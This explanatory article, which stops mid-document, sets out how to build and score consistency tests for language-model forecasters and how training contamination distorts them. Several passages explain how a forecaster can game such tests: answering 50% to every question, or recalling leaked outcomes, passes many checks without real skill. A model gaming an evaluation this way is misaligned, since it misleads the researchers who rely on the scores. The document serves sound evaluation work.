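# Building consistency tests for language-model forecasters that are free of training contamination

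## What a consistency test is, and what contamination does to it

A consistency test is a way to grade a forecaster before the outcomes are known. The forecaster is a language model that gives probabilities for future events, with or without a search engine and other tools. The tester asks the model several related questions about the future, collects a probability for each, and measures how far the answers break the rules of probability.

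A consistency test is built from yes/no forecasting questions. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) write each question as a title, a body of detailed resolution criteria and a resolution date. The criteria define in advance what will count as a yes. A *base question* is a single question of this kind from which a tester builds others.

Once the date has passed, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. A forecast of 70% for something that then happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower is better. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes, so a score above 0.25 is worse than making no forecast.

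A consistency test can find mistakes in a model's forecasts without knowing what happened. Suppose a model gives the Democrats a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election and, in a separate session, gives the Republicans 60% as well. Both can't win, so the probabilities should add up to at most 100%, but they add up to 120%. If we treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if that party wins, a bettor can sell the model both tickets for $1.20 and pay out at most $1, making at least 20 cents whoever wins. A set of bets that guarantees the model a loss is called a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) bases its test on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a finite collection of probabilities is consistent if and only if there is no Dutch book against it.

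The two election questions form a *tuple*, a set of questions whose logical relation the tester knows. A *check* is a tuple together with the condition its answers must satisfy (here, a sum of no more than 1). A check's *relation type* is the kind of logical rule it uses, such as the rule for an event and its negation, for two events and their conjunction, or for a conditional probability. The *violation* is the amount by which the answers miss the condition, 0.20 in the election case. An *arbitrage score* measures the violation as the profit a bettor could guarantee.

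A violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not which one. Answers with no violations can still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No bettor can make a Dutch book against this forecaster, even though the forecasts are terrible.

### Why grade forecasts without outcomes

The best way to test a forecaster is to ask about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, wait, and score the answers as the events resolve. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that this takes months or years. It may take decades for the long-range questions on which governments and companies most want advice. So researchers backtest, which means they ask about past events and have the model forecast as if from an earlier date.

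Backtesting works only if the model has not read how things turned out. The standard safeguard is to ask only about events after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. Paleka, Goel and colleagues consider cutoffs only a rough guide. Developers publish them to warn users when answers may become unreliable, not to keep test data separate from training data, and data collected late in training, such as users' ratings of answers, can contain information from after the stated date. The model's release date is a firm bound. A consistency test can avoid most of this problem because the tester can ask about 2028 or 2040 and score the answers without waiting for the outcomes.

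Human judgement is also becoming less useful as a benchmark. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a tournament, FutureEval, in which AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap consistent with chance (p = 0.935). On a yes/no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by 20.03 points, meaning they gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By summer 2026, the shortfall was about 0.25%. When Wilson ranked people and bots individually, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten.

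ForecastBench, a benchmark that constantly adds new questions, shows similar results. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The announcement lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. On questions from prediction markets, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median. The institute says it last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* mainly objects that the machines improve every month while the human baseline stays fixed. The objection is fair, but it does not apply to FutureEval, where humans and machines answered in the same season.

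Parity in accuracy has not made AI forecasters consistent. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) puts the models close to the best humans and remarks that they "understand probabilities add to 100%". He is a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, and a year earlier he had thought the models uncompetitive. His remark is too generous to some of them. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, with news search attached. On pairs made of an event and its negation, the paper reports a squared error of 0.047, which means the two probabilities typically summed to about 20 percentage points above or below 100%. Newer models may well do better. AI systems have also done poorly on conditional questions ("if the Democrats win, will the stock market crash?"). About a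 year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found them significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement, with the machines still behind the top superforecasters.

### From chess boards to elections

The idea comes from metamorphic testing, a technique in software testing. A programmer who does not know a program's correct output can still run it on related inputs and check that the outputs are related in the way they should be. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies this to models whose individual decisions nobody can grade, either because the model is better than any human judge or because the truth cannot be determined.

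Fluri and colleagues tested consistency in chess, where rotating or reflecting a board doesn't change who should win if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far above human level, usually gave such boards similar evaluations, but in the worst examples they print, a rotation or reflection changed the engine's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%. They also had GPT-3.5-turbo make bail decisions and found that adding crimes to a suspect's record sometimes improved the odds of release.

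Forecasts should follow the rules of probability. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup has to give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 did badly on rules as simple as this. When asked to predict a sporting record in successive years, they gave forecasts in which the record got worse, which is impossible.

Fluri and colleagues scored each type of check on its own scale. Paleka and colleagues (ICLR 2025) scored ten relation types on one scale, the arbitrage score, and automated the whole process, from writing base questions to scoring the answers. They compared the results with Brier scores on resolved questions and found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. They also released 3,000 tuples about events dated as late as 2028, which nobody could then score any other way. Andrews and Sarkar have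 since tested whole sets of answers instead of single rules. They ask a model about many overlapping ranges for a stock's return and compute the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against all the answers together.

### What contamination does to the score

In an ordinary benchmark, such as a mathematics test, exposure in training pushes the score in one direction, upward. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes a model that has practised on many problems of the same kind from a model that has seen the test problems themselves. Either can raise the score without better reasoning. In the second case, accuracy rises because the leaked answers are correct. The same happens in forecasting tests that score against outcomes, where a model that has read the result gets a better Brier score than its forecasting ability justifies.

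How contamination affects a consistency test depends on what leaked into the training data. For example, a forecaster's probabilities for "Will the governing party win the next election?" and "Will the governing party fail to win the next election?" must add up to 1. In this example, the party goes on to win. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| What the model has been through | "Win" | "Fail to win" | Violation | Brier score |
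|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exposure | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.231 |
| Outcome leakage | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Question leakage alone | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.231 |
| Targeted training (a crude kind) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.250 |

*Outcome leakage* means that the model has learned, in training or through search, how the event turned out. Its answers move towards 0 and 1, and it looks more consistent than it is, because the true outcomes pass every check. Either the party won or it didn't, so the outcomes, coded as 1 and 0, add up to 1, and a model that repeats them will be consistent too. Andrews and Sarkar warn that several of their fifteen models had knowledge cutoffs later than the stock returns in the test, which may improve the accuracy figures for those models. They add that their measure of inconsistency remains well defined and would be zero for a model that had memorized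 the outcome. This is a problem for comparing models, because a model can get a perfect consistency score by recalling outcomes.

A leak can be partial. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models the contaminated forecast as (1 − w) times the honest forecast plus w times the outcome, where w runs from 0 (no leak) to 1 (full recall). The remaining error is (1 − w) times the honest error. Because the Brier score squares the error, w = 0.5 gives 75% of the improvement that full recall would give. Under the same model, the answers in the election pair become 0.80 and 0.275 at w = 0.5. This halves the violation, from 0.15 to 0.075, because the outcomes themselves add up to 1.

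This holds if the leak reaches both questions equally. A model might recall the result when the wording resembles a headline and miss it when the wording is roundabout. It would then answer 0.98 to "win" but stay at 0.55 on "fail to win", a violation of 0.53, which is far worse than with no leak. Contamination is more likely to make a model look consistent, but a large violation doesn't show that the model is clean. Some scoring rules, such as the arbitrage score that Paleka and colleagues use, complicate this further because they weigh a given gap more heavily when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

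Keeping the questions secret also does little to prevent this kind of leak. As Zhang and Stadie stress, the outcome reaches the model through ordinary text written after the event, such as news reports of the election, and that text need not contain the test question.

*Question leakage* means that the text of the test questions was in the training data, with or without the outcomes. Suppose a consistency check asks for the probabilities of two complementary outcomes of an election that hasn't happened yet. If only the text of the questions leaked, it gives away no answer, because the check has no answer key. The rule that the two probabilities must add up to 1 is already public, and it allows 0.60 and 0.40 as well as 0.10 and 0.90, so a model that has memorized both questions still has to choose a probability for each. In a mathematics benchmark, a leaked problem often comes with its solution,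 which would raise the score. This argument rests on how the test works, not on experimental results, but it is hard to see how it could fail as long as nothing else leaks with the text.

Questions from forecasting platforms come with other people's forecasts, which often end up in training data. Paleka, Goel and colleagues mention a Manifold question about whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the mathematical olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their bets since May 2023. If a model has learned a market price of 0.70 for "win" and recognizes "fail to win" as the opposite, it can answer 0.70 and 0.30 and look consistent by relying on the market's judgement. If it doesn't recognize the opposite, it may answer 0.70 and 0.55 and look less consistent than it would have without the price. We therefore can't predict whether this contamination will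 raise or lower a model's measured consistency. Outcomes can also enter the training data later. Some of the questions that Paleka and colleagues wrote for their long-range set can resolve before 2028, and the next model trained on the news after that may have learned the outcomes.

*Targeted training* is training or post-processing meant to lower the violations that the test measures. It need only involve the test's rules, not its questions. A model that learns to answer 50% to every question satisfies the condition on the election pair perfectly, and Paleka and colleagues observe that it would pass their negation check, their paraphrase check and one of their checks on conditional probabilities. In the table, it has the lowest violation and the worst Brier score. Targeted training can therefore make forecasts more consistent but less accurate, unlike practice for a mathematics test, which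 at least produces more correct answers on that test.

Real methods are subtler than this, but they carry the same risk. Yuan and colleagues had a language model reconcile inconsistent forecasts without special training. It removed every violation they measured, but the Brier score got 3.98% worse. A method they trained on accuracy and consistency together improved both, so targeted training is not always harmful, but it makes a low violation score weak evidence of skill. Researchers are already exploring such training. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) lists earlier work that fine-tunes models on a self-consistency loss and a proposal to reward forecasters for consistency during training. By contrast, in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training on how events turned out lowered arbitrage scores by 15% overall without targeting any check, so a tester has no reason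 to count that gain as contamination.

How easily a developer can train towards a test depends partly on its *pool*, which is all the checks the test can draw from, whether stored or generated on demand. A narrow fix is easier to find for a few hundred fixed negation pairs than for many relation types over fresh events. Paleka and colleagues expect that a forecaster without a consistent picture of the world would struggle to satisfy all those relations. A test reaches *saturation* when scores are so good, or so shaped by targeted training, that it no longer separates forecasters by skill. A model that always answers 50% would be enough to saturate a test made only of negation pairs.

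## Which logical rules to test and how to score a violation

The rules in a consistency test are based on de Finetti's theorem that a forecaster's probabilities are consistent if and only if there is no Dutch book against them. A Dutch book is a set of bets, priced at the forecaster's probabilities, that loses the forecaster money whatever happens.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows which bets to place when a forecaster breaks each rule. Suppose two parties can't both win an election. A forecaster gives them probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20, but gives "one of these two parties wins" a probability of 0.40. For each event, the forecaster will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, at a price that matches its probability. A bettor sells the forecaster the two single-party tickets for a total of $0.50 and buys the joint ticket for $0.40. If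 either party wins, the bettor pays out $1 and collects $1, and if neither wins, no ticket pays, so the bettor keeps $0.10 either way.

Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets at consistent prices guarantees a loss. A violation score of zero over a whole set of answers therefore means exactly that at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes fits them all. De Finetti called such answers "coherent", and many papers still do. The word means the same as "consistent" here.

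Philosophers dispute what a sure loss proves about a person. People can refuse to bet, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, reversing every bet would give the inconsistent person a sure gain. These objections matter little for a test, because no money changes hands. Consistency also has a justification that doesn't involve betting, which *Probability Contracts* (2026) credits to Predd and colleagues. For any inconsistent set of forecasts, some consistent set gets a better score whatever happens, provided the scoring rule rewards honest probabilities, as the Brier score does.

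Whether a loss is certain "whatever happens" depends on which outcomes the tester lists as possible, so a test can go wrong if the list is incomplete. If a tester treats "the governing party wins" and "the main opposition party wins" as complementary, a forecaster that sensibly leaves 5% for a third party and answers 0.55 and 0.40 will look inconsistent.

### The ten relation types

Paleka and colleagues turned the rules of probability into ten relation types. In the table, P, Q and R are events, and F is the forecaster's answer. ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or", including the case where both happen.

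| Relation type | Questions in the tuple | Condition in words | Condition in symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P; ¬P | The two answers add up to 1 | F(P) + F(¬P) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P; the same event reworded as Q | The answers are equal | F(P) = F(Q) |
| Consequence | P; Q, where P implies Q | P is no more likely than Q | F(P) ≤ F(Q) |
| And | P; Q; P∧Q | "Both" is no more likely than either event alone, and at least as likely as the excess of their sum over 1 | max(F(P) + F(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ F(P∧Q) ≤ min(F(P), F(Q)) |
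| Or | P; Q; P∨Q | "At least one" is no less likely than either event alone, and no more likely than their sum | max(F(P), F(Q)) ≤ F(P∨Q) ≤ min(1, F(P) + F(Q)) |
| AndOr | P; Q; P∧Q; P∨Q | The two single events add up to "both" plus "at least one" | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P∧Q) + F(P∨Q) |
| But | P; ¬P∧Q; P∨Q | "At least one" equals P plus "Q without P" | F(P∨Q) = F(P) + F(¬P∧Q) |
| Cond | P; Q given P; P∧Q | P times "Q given P" equals "both" | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P∧Q) |
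| CondCond | P; Q given P; R given P∧Q; P∧Q∧R | The chain of three probabilities multiplies to "all three" | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P∧Q) = F(P∧Q∧R) |
| ExpEvidence | P; Q; P given Q; P given ¬Q | P equals the average of its two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely Q is | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given ¬Q) × (1 − F(Q)) |

These rules differ in strictness. Consequence, And and Or only set bounds, which can be wide. If a forecaster gives P 0.60 and Q 0.50, it can answer anything from 0.10 to 0.50 for "both" and still pass the And check. The other seven relation types are equations, which allow no such range. Paleka and colleagues report that o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed 24% of And checks on questions from forecasting platforms, and 65% of checks for AndOr, one of the equations. The difference in strictness probably explains part of that gap.

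A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes Negation, Paraphrase, ExpEvidence, Consequence, And, Or and AndOr. It fails But, because 0.5 doesn't equal 0.5 + 0.5, and it fails Cond, because 0.5 × 0.5 doesn't equal 0.5. It fails CondCond for the same reason as Cond. Any test should therefore include at least one of But, Cond and CondCond. Negation and Cond together rule out every forecaster that gives one fixed answer, since Negation allows only 0.5 and Cond only 0 or 1. Conditional checks like Cond also tracked accuracy more closely than most other checks.

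The list isn't exhaustive. Paleka and colleagues suggest a comparative check, in which the tester also asks the model which of two events is more likely and compares its answer with the probabilities it gave for each. They also mention monotonicity checks, such as the questions Fluri and colleagues asked about a sporting record in successive years.

None of the ten checks measures how a forecaster revises its forecasts after news. Paleka and colleagues left out a check on updating because Cond, CondCond and ExpEvidence already cover conditional probabilities. But asking "if the bill passes, will the minister resign?" is different from telling the model that the bill has passed and asking again, so a tester who cares about updating has to add a check for it. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) works out the Dutch book for updating, with a bettor who trades both before and after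 the news. Suppose a forecaster gives an event 40% today, but its forecasts after each possible piece of news average 50%, weighted by the probability it gives each piece. If D is the gap between the two figures, the bettor can secure a fraction D/(1 + D) of the starting money, and no strategy guarantees more. Here D is 0.10, so the fraction is about 9%.

### Why a violation needs a common scale

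The simplest score is the size of the gap. Fluri and colleagues used it for negation, measuring how far the sum of the two answers was from 1. For paraphrases, they took the largest difference between any two wordings. For monotonic quantities, they used the rank correlation between the forecasts and the years, which ignores the size of the changes. A forecast 100-metre record that rises by a hundredth of a second at every date therefore gets the maximum violation of 1. For Bayes' rule, they computed F(A given B) × F(B) and F(B given A) × F(A), which should be equal, and took the square root of the difference.

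They then counted any violation above 0.2 as strong, whatever the rule. Using the same threshold is misleading because the Bayes' rule score takes a square root. A difference of just over 0.04 is enough to count as strong under Bayes' rule, while the answers to a negation pair have to be off by more than 0.20. GPT-4 had strong violations on 10.9% of negation pairs and 58.8% of Bayes' rule tuples. Conditional questions may well have been harder for it, but we can't tell how much harder from these two figures.

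Betting profit offers a common scale for violations, but it depends on the size of the bets. A bettor who can win 10 cents from a Dutch book can win $10 by making every bet a hundred times larger. For this reason, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses Dutch books only as a yes/no diagnostic. To score a violation by profit, a tester has to limit the bettor. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) traces the practice of dividing the guaranteed loss by a measure of the stakes to Schervish and colleagues in 2002. Andrews and Sarkar follow this approach by capping the total stake. Paleka and colleagues instead let the price move against the bettor.

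### The arbitrage score

The moving price comes from a logarithmic market maker, an automatic trader in prediction markets that always quotes a price and shifts it as people buy and sell. In Paleka and colleagues' version, a bettor who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p gains ln(p/p₀) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm. One of the two is always negative, so moving a single price risks a loss. A guaranteed profit requires at least two questions with inconsistent prices.

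Take a negation pair with answers a for P and b for ¬P. The bettor moves the price of P to p and the price of ¬P to 1 − p. The profit is:

- if P happens: ln(p/a) + ln(p/(1 − b))
- if P does not happen: ln((1 − p)/(1 − a)) + ln((1 − p)/b)

Raising p increases the profit in the first line and reduces it in the second. The bettor wants the worst case to be as good as possible, which means choosing the p that makes the two lines equal. Setting them equal and solving gives

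p/(1 − p) = √(a(1 − b)) / √((1 − a)b).

Putting this p back into either line gives the arbitrage score:

score = −2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

With answers of 0.5 and 0.6, the square roots are 0.4472 and 0.5477, which add up to 0.9949 and give a score of 0.010. The bettor achieves this score by moving the prices to about 0.449 and 0.551. Answers of 0.6 and 0.6 double the gap and quadruple the score to 0.041, because for small violations the score grows with the square of the gap. For 0.5 and 0.51, the score is only 0.0001.

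Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the score is 0.01 or more. They chose this threshold to match a forecaster giving two complementary events probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, which total 110%. The threshold is a convention, so a failure rate means little unless the tester reports the threshold with it.

The Paraphrase score uses the same formula, with 1 − b replaced by the answer to the second wording. Answers of 0.7 and 0.4 to two wordings of one question score 0.095. With more than two wordings, the price that equalises the profits is the one whose log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal the average of the answers' log-odds.

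Conditional questions are more complicated because a bet on "Q given P" is void if P doesn't happen, and the bettor gets the money back. Suppose a forecaster gives P a probability of 0.5, Q given P 0.6, and "both" 0.4. The first two answers imply 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for "both", so the third is too high. The bettor now has to equalise profits across three outcomes, and does so by moving the prices to 0.535, 0.652 and their product, 0.348.

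| Outcome | Bet on P | Bet on Q given P | Bet on "both" | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q both happen | 0.0668 | 0.0826 | −0.1383 | 0.0111 |
| P happens without Q | 0.0668 | −0.1383 | 0.0826 | 0.0111 |
| P does not happen | −0.0715 | void | 0.0826 | 0.0111 |

The score is about 0.011, just over the threshold. It has a closed formula, −2 ln( √(mc) + √((1 − m)(1 − c)) ), where m is F(P) × F(Q given P) and c is F(P∧Q). This is the Paraphrase formula applied to two estimates of the same event, the implied 0.30 and the stated 0.40. When a relation's equations are too unwieldy to solve by hand, Paleka and colleagues use a numerical method that gradually shifts all the prices so that the profit grows equally in every outcome, and stops when no more profit is possible.

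This score can also be understood without imagining a bettor. The logarithmic score of a forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, and the bettor's profit equals the amount by which the corrected answers would outscore the original ones. For the 0.5 and 0.6 pair, replacing the answers with 0.449 and 0.551 improves the total logarithmic score by 0.010 whether P happens or not. The profit can also be read as a distance. Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016), in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, prove that the largest guaranteed profit against a market maker of this family equals the distance from its prices to the nearest consistent prices. For a logarithmic market maker, that distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Their proof covers ordinary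 questions and would need a small extension to cover void bets.

### The frequentist score

Even a good forecaster gives slightly different answers when asked twice. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an election model that puts a candidate at 48% on one run and 50% on the next, a difference that is no reason to discard the model. Their second score tests whether a violation is larger than such noise would produce.

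They imagine a forecaster that has a perfect simulator of the world, runs it n times for each question and reports how often the event occurred. Its answers are right on average, but each carries a random error with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Errors on P and ¬P are independent, so the two answers rarely add up to exactly 1. The frequentist score for negation divides the gap by the size of this noise, leaving out the factor that depends on n:

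score = |F(P) + F(¬P) − 1| / √( F(P)(1 − F(P)) + F(¬P)(1 − F(¬P)) + 0.001 ).

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when both answers are 0 or 1. For other relation types, the score is also the amount by which the answers miss the condition, divided by the noise the simulated forecaster would show on that tuple. For an inequality such as Consequence, the score is zero unless the answers break the bound.

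The threshold depends on how many simulations a tester assumes. Paleka and colleagues take n = 400, which makes 1/√n equal to 0.05, and allow 2.58 standard deviations, the usual cutoff for 99% confidence. Multiplying the two gives a threshold of 0.129. Answers of 0.5 and 0.59 score 0.128 and just pass, while answers of 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.143 and fail.

The two thresholds agree closely because Paleka and colleagues chose 400 and 2.58 to make them agree, and because the arbitrage score is about half the square of the frequentist score for small violations of rules without conditional questions. The frequentist threshold of 0.129 corresponds to an arbitrage score of about 0.0083 (half of 0.129²), slightly below the arbitrage threshold of 0.01, so the frequentist test is a little stricter. If the answer to P is 0.5, the answer to ¬P can go up to about 0.591 under the frequentist threshold and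 0.599 under the arbitrage one.

The arbitrage and frequentist scores agree less closely when a check includes a conditional question. A simulator can estimate "Q given P" only from the runs in which P occurred, about 200 out of 400 if P has a probability of 0.5, so this answer should be noisier than the others. The frequentist formula treats it as if it came from all 400 runs and so allows less deviation. The conditional example above has a frequentist score of 0.160, and half the square of that is 0.0128, compared with an arbitrage score of 0.0111. The o1-mini results fit this pattern. On platform questions, the model failed 58% of negation checks by the arbitrage threshold and 61% by the frequentist one. The gap is wider for Cond (41% and 52%) and ExpEvidence (47% and 69%). It is also wide for the But check (60% and 79%), which has no conditional question, and the noise formula doesn't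 explain why.

### Scoring all the answers at once

A forecaster's answers can satisfy one rule while breaking another. Suppose a forecaster gives P and Q 0.5 each, "both" 0.6 and "at least one" 0.4. The AndOr equation holds, since each side adds up to 1.0, and the frequentist AndOr score is zero. Yet "both" can't be more likely than "at least one". A separate And or Or check would expose the mistake.

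Andrews and Sarkar avoid the problem by testing everything the rules of probability imply for a set of questions. They first list the most specific outcomes the questions can distinguish. Then they build a matrix with a row for each event and a column for each outcome, and enter 1 where the outcome makes the event true and 0 where it doesn't. The bettor puts a stake on each event, positive to buy and negative to sell. A stake of s on an event priced at p earns s(1 − p) if the event happens and loses sp if it doesn't. The absolute values of the stakes may add up to at most 1. The score is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee whatever the outcome.

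Finding it is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that ordinary software solves quickly. Because de Finetti's theorem holds in both directions, a model that passes can't fail any further test of consistency on the same data, a point *Revealed Rationality* makes about tests of this kind.

In one example, a model forecast the next day's return on a stock. It assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a fall of up to one standard deviation, 0.3833 to a rise of less than one standard deviation (or no change), and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The probabilities for the narrow ranges add up to 0.7833, so a ticket on the combined range is overpriced by 0.0334. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the combined one.

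| Bet | Small fall | Small rise | Any larger move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 1/3 of "small fall" at 0.4000 | 0.2000 | −0.1333 | −0.1333 |
| Buy 1/3 of "small rise" at 0.3833 | −0.1278 | 0.2056 | −0.1278 |
| Sell 1/3 of "either" at 0.8167 | −0.0611 | −0.0611 | 0.2722 |
| Total (before rounding) | 0.0111 | 0.0111 | 0.0111 |

The profit of 0.0111 is also the distance from the forecaster's answers to the nearest consistent set, where distance means the largest change to any single answer. Raising the answer for each narrow range by 0.0111 and lowering the answer for the combined range by 0.0111 gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, which are consistent up to rounding. Every other consistent set requires changing at least one answer by more than 0.0111. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the guaranteed profit always equals this distance.

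The proof first shows that the bettor's worst case over individual outcomes is the same as the worst case over all probability distributions on those outcomes, because an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it. By the minimax theorem, we can then choose the distribution first and the bets second without changing the result. For a fixed distribution, the best bet puts the whole stake on the event whose stated price is furthest from its probability under that distribution, and earns that difference. The last step is to find the distribution that makes this largest difference as small as possible, which is the nearest consistent forecast.

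In the example with P, Q, "both" and "at least one", the score is 0.10 because the forecaster would have to lower "both" and raise "at least one" by 0.10 each, to 0.5.

For conditional questions, the payoffs of a conditional bet replace an ordinary row in the program. A bet on "Q given P" at 0.6 gains 0.4 per unit of stake if both events happen, loses 0.6 if only P happens, and is void otherwise. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, handle conditional probabilities this way and connect measures of distance with measures of betting loss. For the earlier conditional example (0.5, 0.6 and 0.4), the guaranteed profit is 0.038. Their treatment accepts any answer to "Q given P" if P has a probability of zero, so testers should avoid conditions that a forecaster may consider impossible.

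### Choosing between the scores

The table applies the three scores to negation pairs.

| Answers to P and ¬P | Gap | Arbitrage (fails at 0.01) | Frequentist (fails above 0.129) | Linear program (no set threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.128 | 0.045 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.143 | 0.050 |
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.041 | 0.288 | 0.100 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.057 | 0.303 | 0.050 |
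| 1.00 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.096 | 0.005 |

The three scores have different units. An arbitrage score is a gain in logarithmic score, a frequentist score is a number of standard deviations up to a constant factor, and the linear program's score is a change in probability. The last is the easiest to explain to an outsider, because a score of 0.05 means that some answer has to move by at least five percentage points.

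The bigger difference is in how the scores treat answers close to 0 and 1. Paleka and colleagues object to linear measures, such as the linear program, because these treat answers of 0.50 and 0.60 the same as 0.89 and 0.01. Under the arbitrage score, the second pair is more than five times worse. The objection is sound for rare events, where the difference between 1% and 11% may decide whether anyone prepares. But the arbitrage score can penalize extreme answers too heavily. Answers of 1.00 and 0.01 fail even though they miss by only one percentage point, and answers of 1 and 1 have an infinite score, which would make any average that includes it infinite. A tester who uses this score should first limit all answers to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999 and publish the limits, because they determine how much the worst cases count.

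All three scores need to allow for noise. The arbitrage score squares gaps, which keeps small ones small, so forecasts of 48% and 50% on two wordings of the same question score 0.0004. The frequentist score models noise explicitly, but its noise level is based on an assumed ideal forecaster that runs 400 simulations, rather than measured from the forecaster under test. Paleka and colleagues leave that measurement to future work, but a tester can make it by asking each question several times and using the spread of the answers.

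For the linear program, the tolerance should at least cover rounding. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, so rounding can create a profit of at most 0.00005. A forecaster that answers in whole percentages can reach 0.005 by rounding alone. Averaging several answers to each question before computing the profit never gives a higher figure than computing the profit for each run and averaging the results, so a report should state which order it used.

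The linear-program score also depends heavily on which events the tester asks about. Adding a question can raise the score but never lower it. A gap of a given size produces a lower score when it is spread over more answers. In the stock example, a gap of 0.0334 spread over three answers gave a score of 0.0111. If a set consists of unrelated groups, the whole set gets the score of its worst group, because the bettor does best by putting the entire stake there. A set of a thousand unrelated negation pairs would therefore get the score of its worst pair.

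Adding a question that looks harmless can change the score. In an example adapted from De Bona and Finger, a forecaster gives 0.52 to "the governing party wins on a high turnout" and 0.50 to "the governing party wins on a low turnout". These add up to 1.02, and the linear program gives a score of 0.01. The tester then asks whether the governing party will win at all, and the forecaster answers 0.80. This answer is compatible with either of the others alone, but the score rises to 0.073 because the first two should add up to 0.80. De Bona and Finger prove that if a measure is zero only for consistent answers and changes smoothly with the probabilities, removing a question will sometimes change the score even when the question belongs to no minimal contradiction, meaning a contradictory set that becomes consistent when any one member is removed.

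The arbitrage score is the best default for a test that mixes many relation types over unrelated events. It puts all ten relation types on one scale, it can be averaged over tuples, and adding a new tuple doesn't change the existing scores. The frequentist score is more useful for deciding whether an individual failure deserves attention, particularly once the tester has replaced the assumed noise with measured noise.

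The linear program suits dense sets of questions whose outcomes are easy to list, such as price ranges, successive deadlines or the places in a tournament. It is the only one of the three that finds contradictions the tester didn't write a check for. Comparisons are fair only between forecasters that answered the same set. The sets also have to stay fairly small, because twenty independent yes/no events produce more than a million possible outcomes. Kroer and colleagues handled a larger problem, removing inconsistencies from a basketball prediction market with 2⁶³ outcomes, but they needed integer programming to do it.

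Some forecasts are absurd without breaking any rule. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* describes an agent that gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. All three scores are zero for this pair, yet it implies that if Russia did invade another European country, there would be about an 88% chance that it invaded Austria. FutureSearch, which builds forecasting agents, reports that frontier agents rarely fail crude logical checks outright. The forecaster that Yuan and colleagues tested did fail them, but its underlying model is older than the ones FutureSearch used.

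To capture the subtler mistakes, FutureSearch has a language model look through an agent's forecasts for implausible combinations and repair them. The score is the average number of percentage points by which the repair moves a forecast, which ranged from 0.96 to 2.04 across nine agents. This method covers much more than logic, but it depends on the reviewing model's judgments about the world, so a correct forecaster will get a worse score where the reviewer is wrong. Testers who use this measure should report it separately from the logical scores.

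## Finding events whose outcome the model cannot have learned

A forecaster that has learned the outcomes looks more consistent than it is, so a tester needs events whose outcomes nobody knew when the developer finished the model. These events can come from prediction markets, the news, data streams or invented worlds, and some of these sources stay free of contamination much longer than others.

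### Which dates to compare

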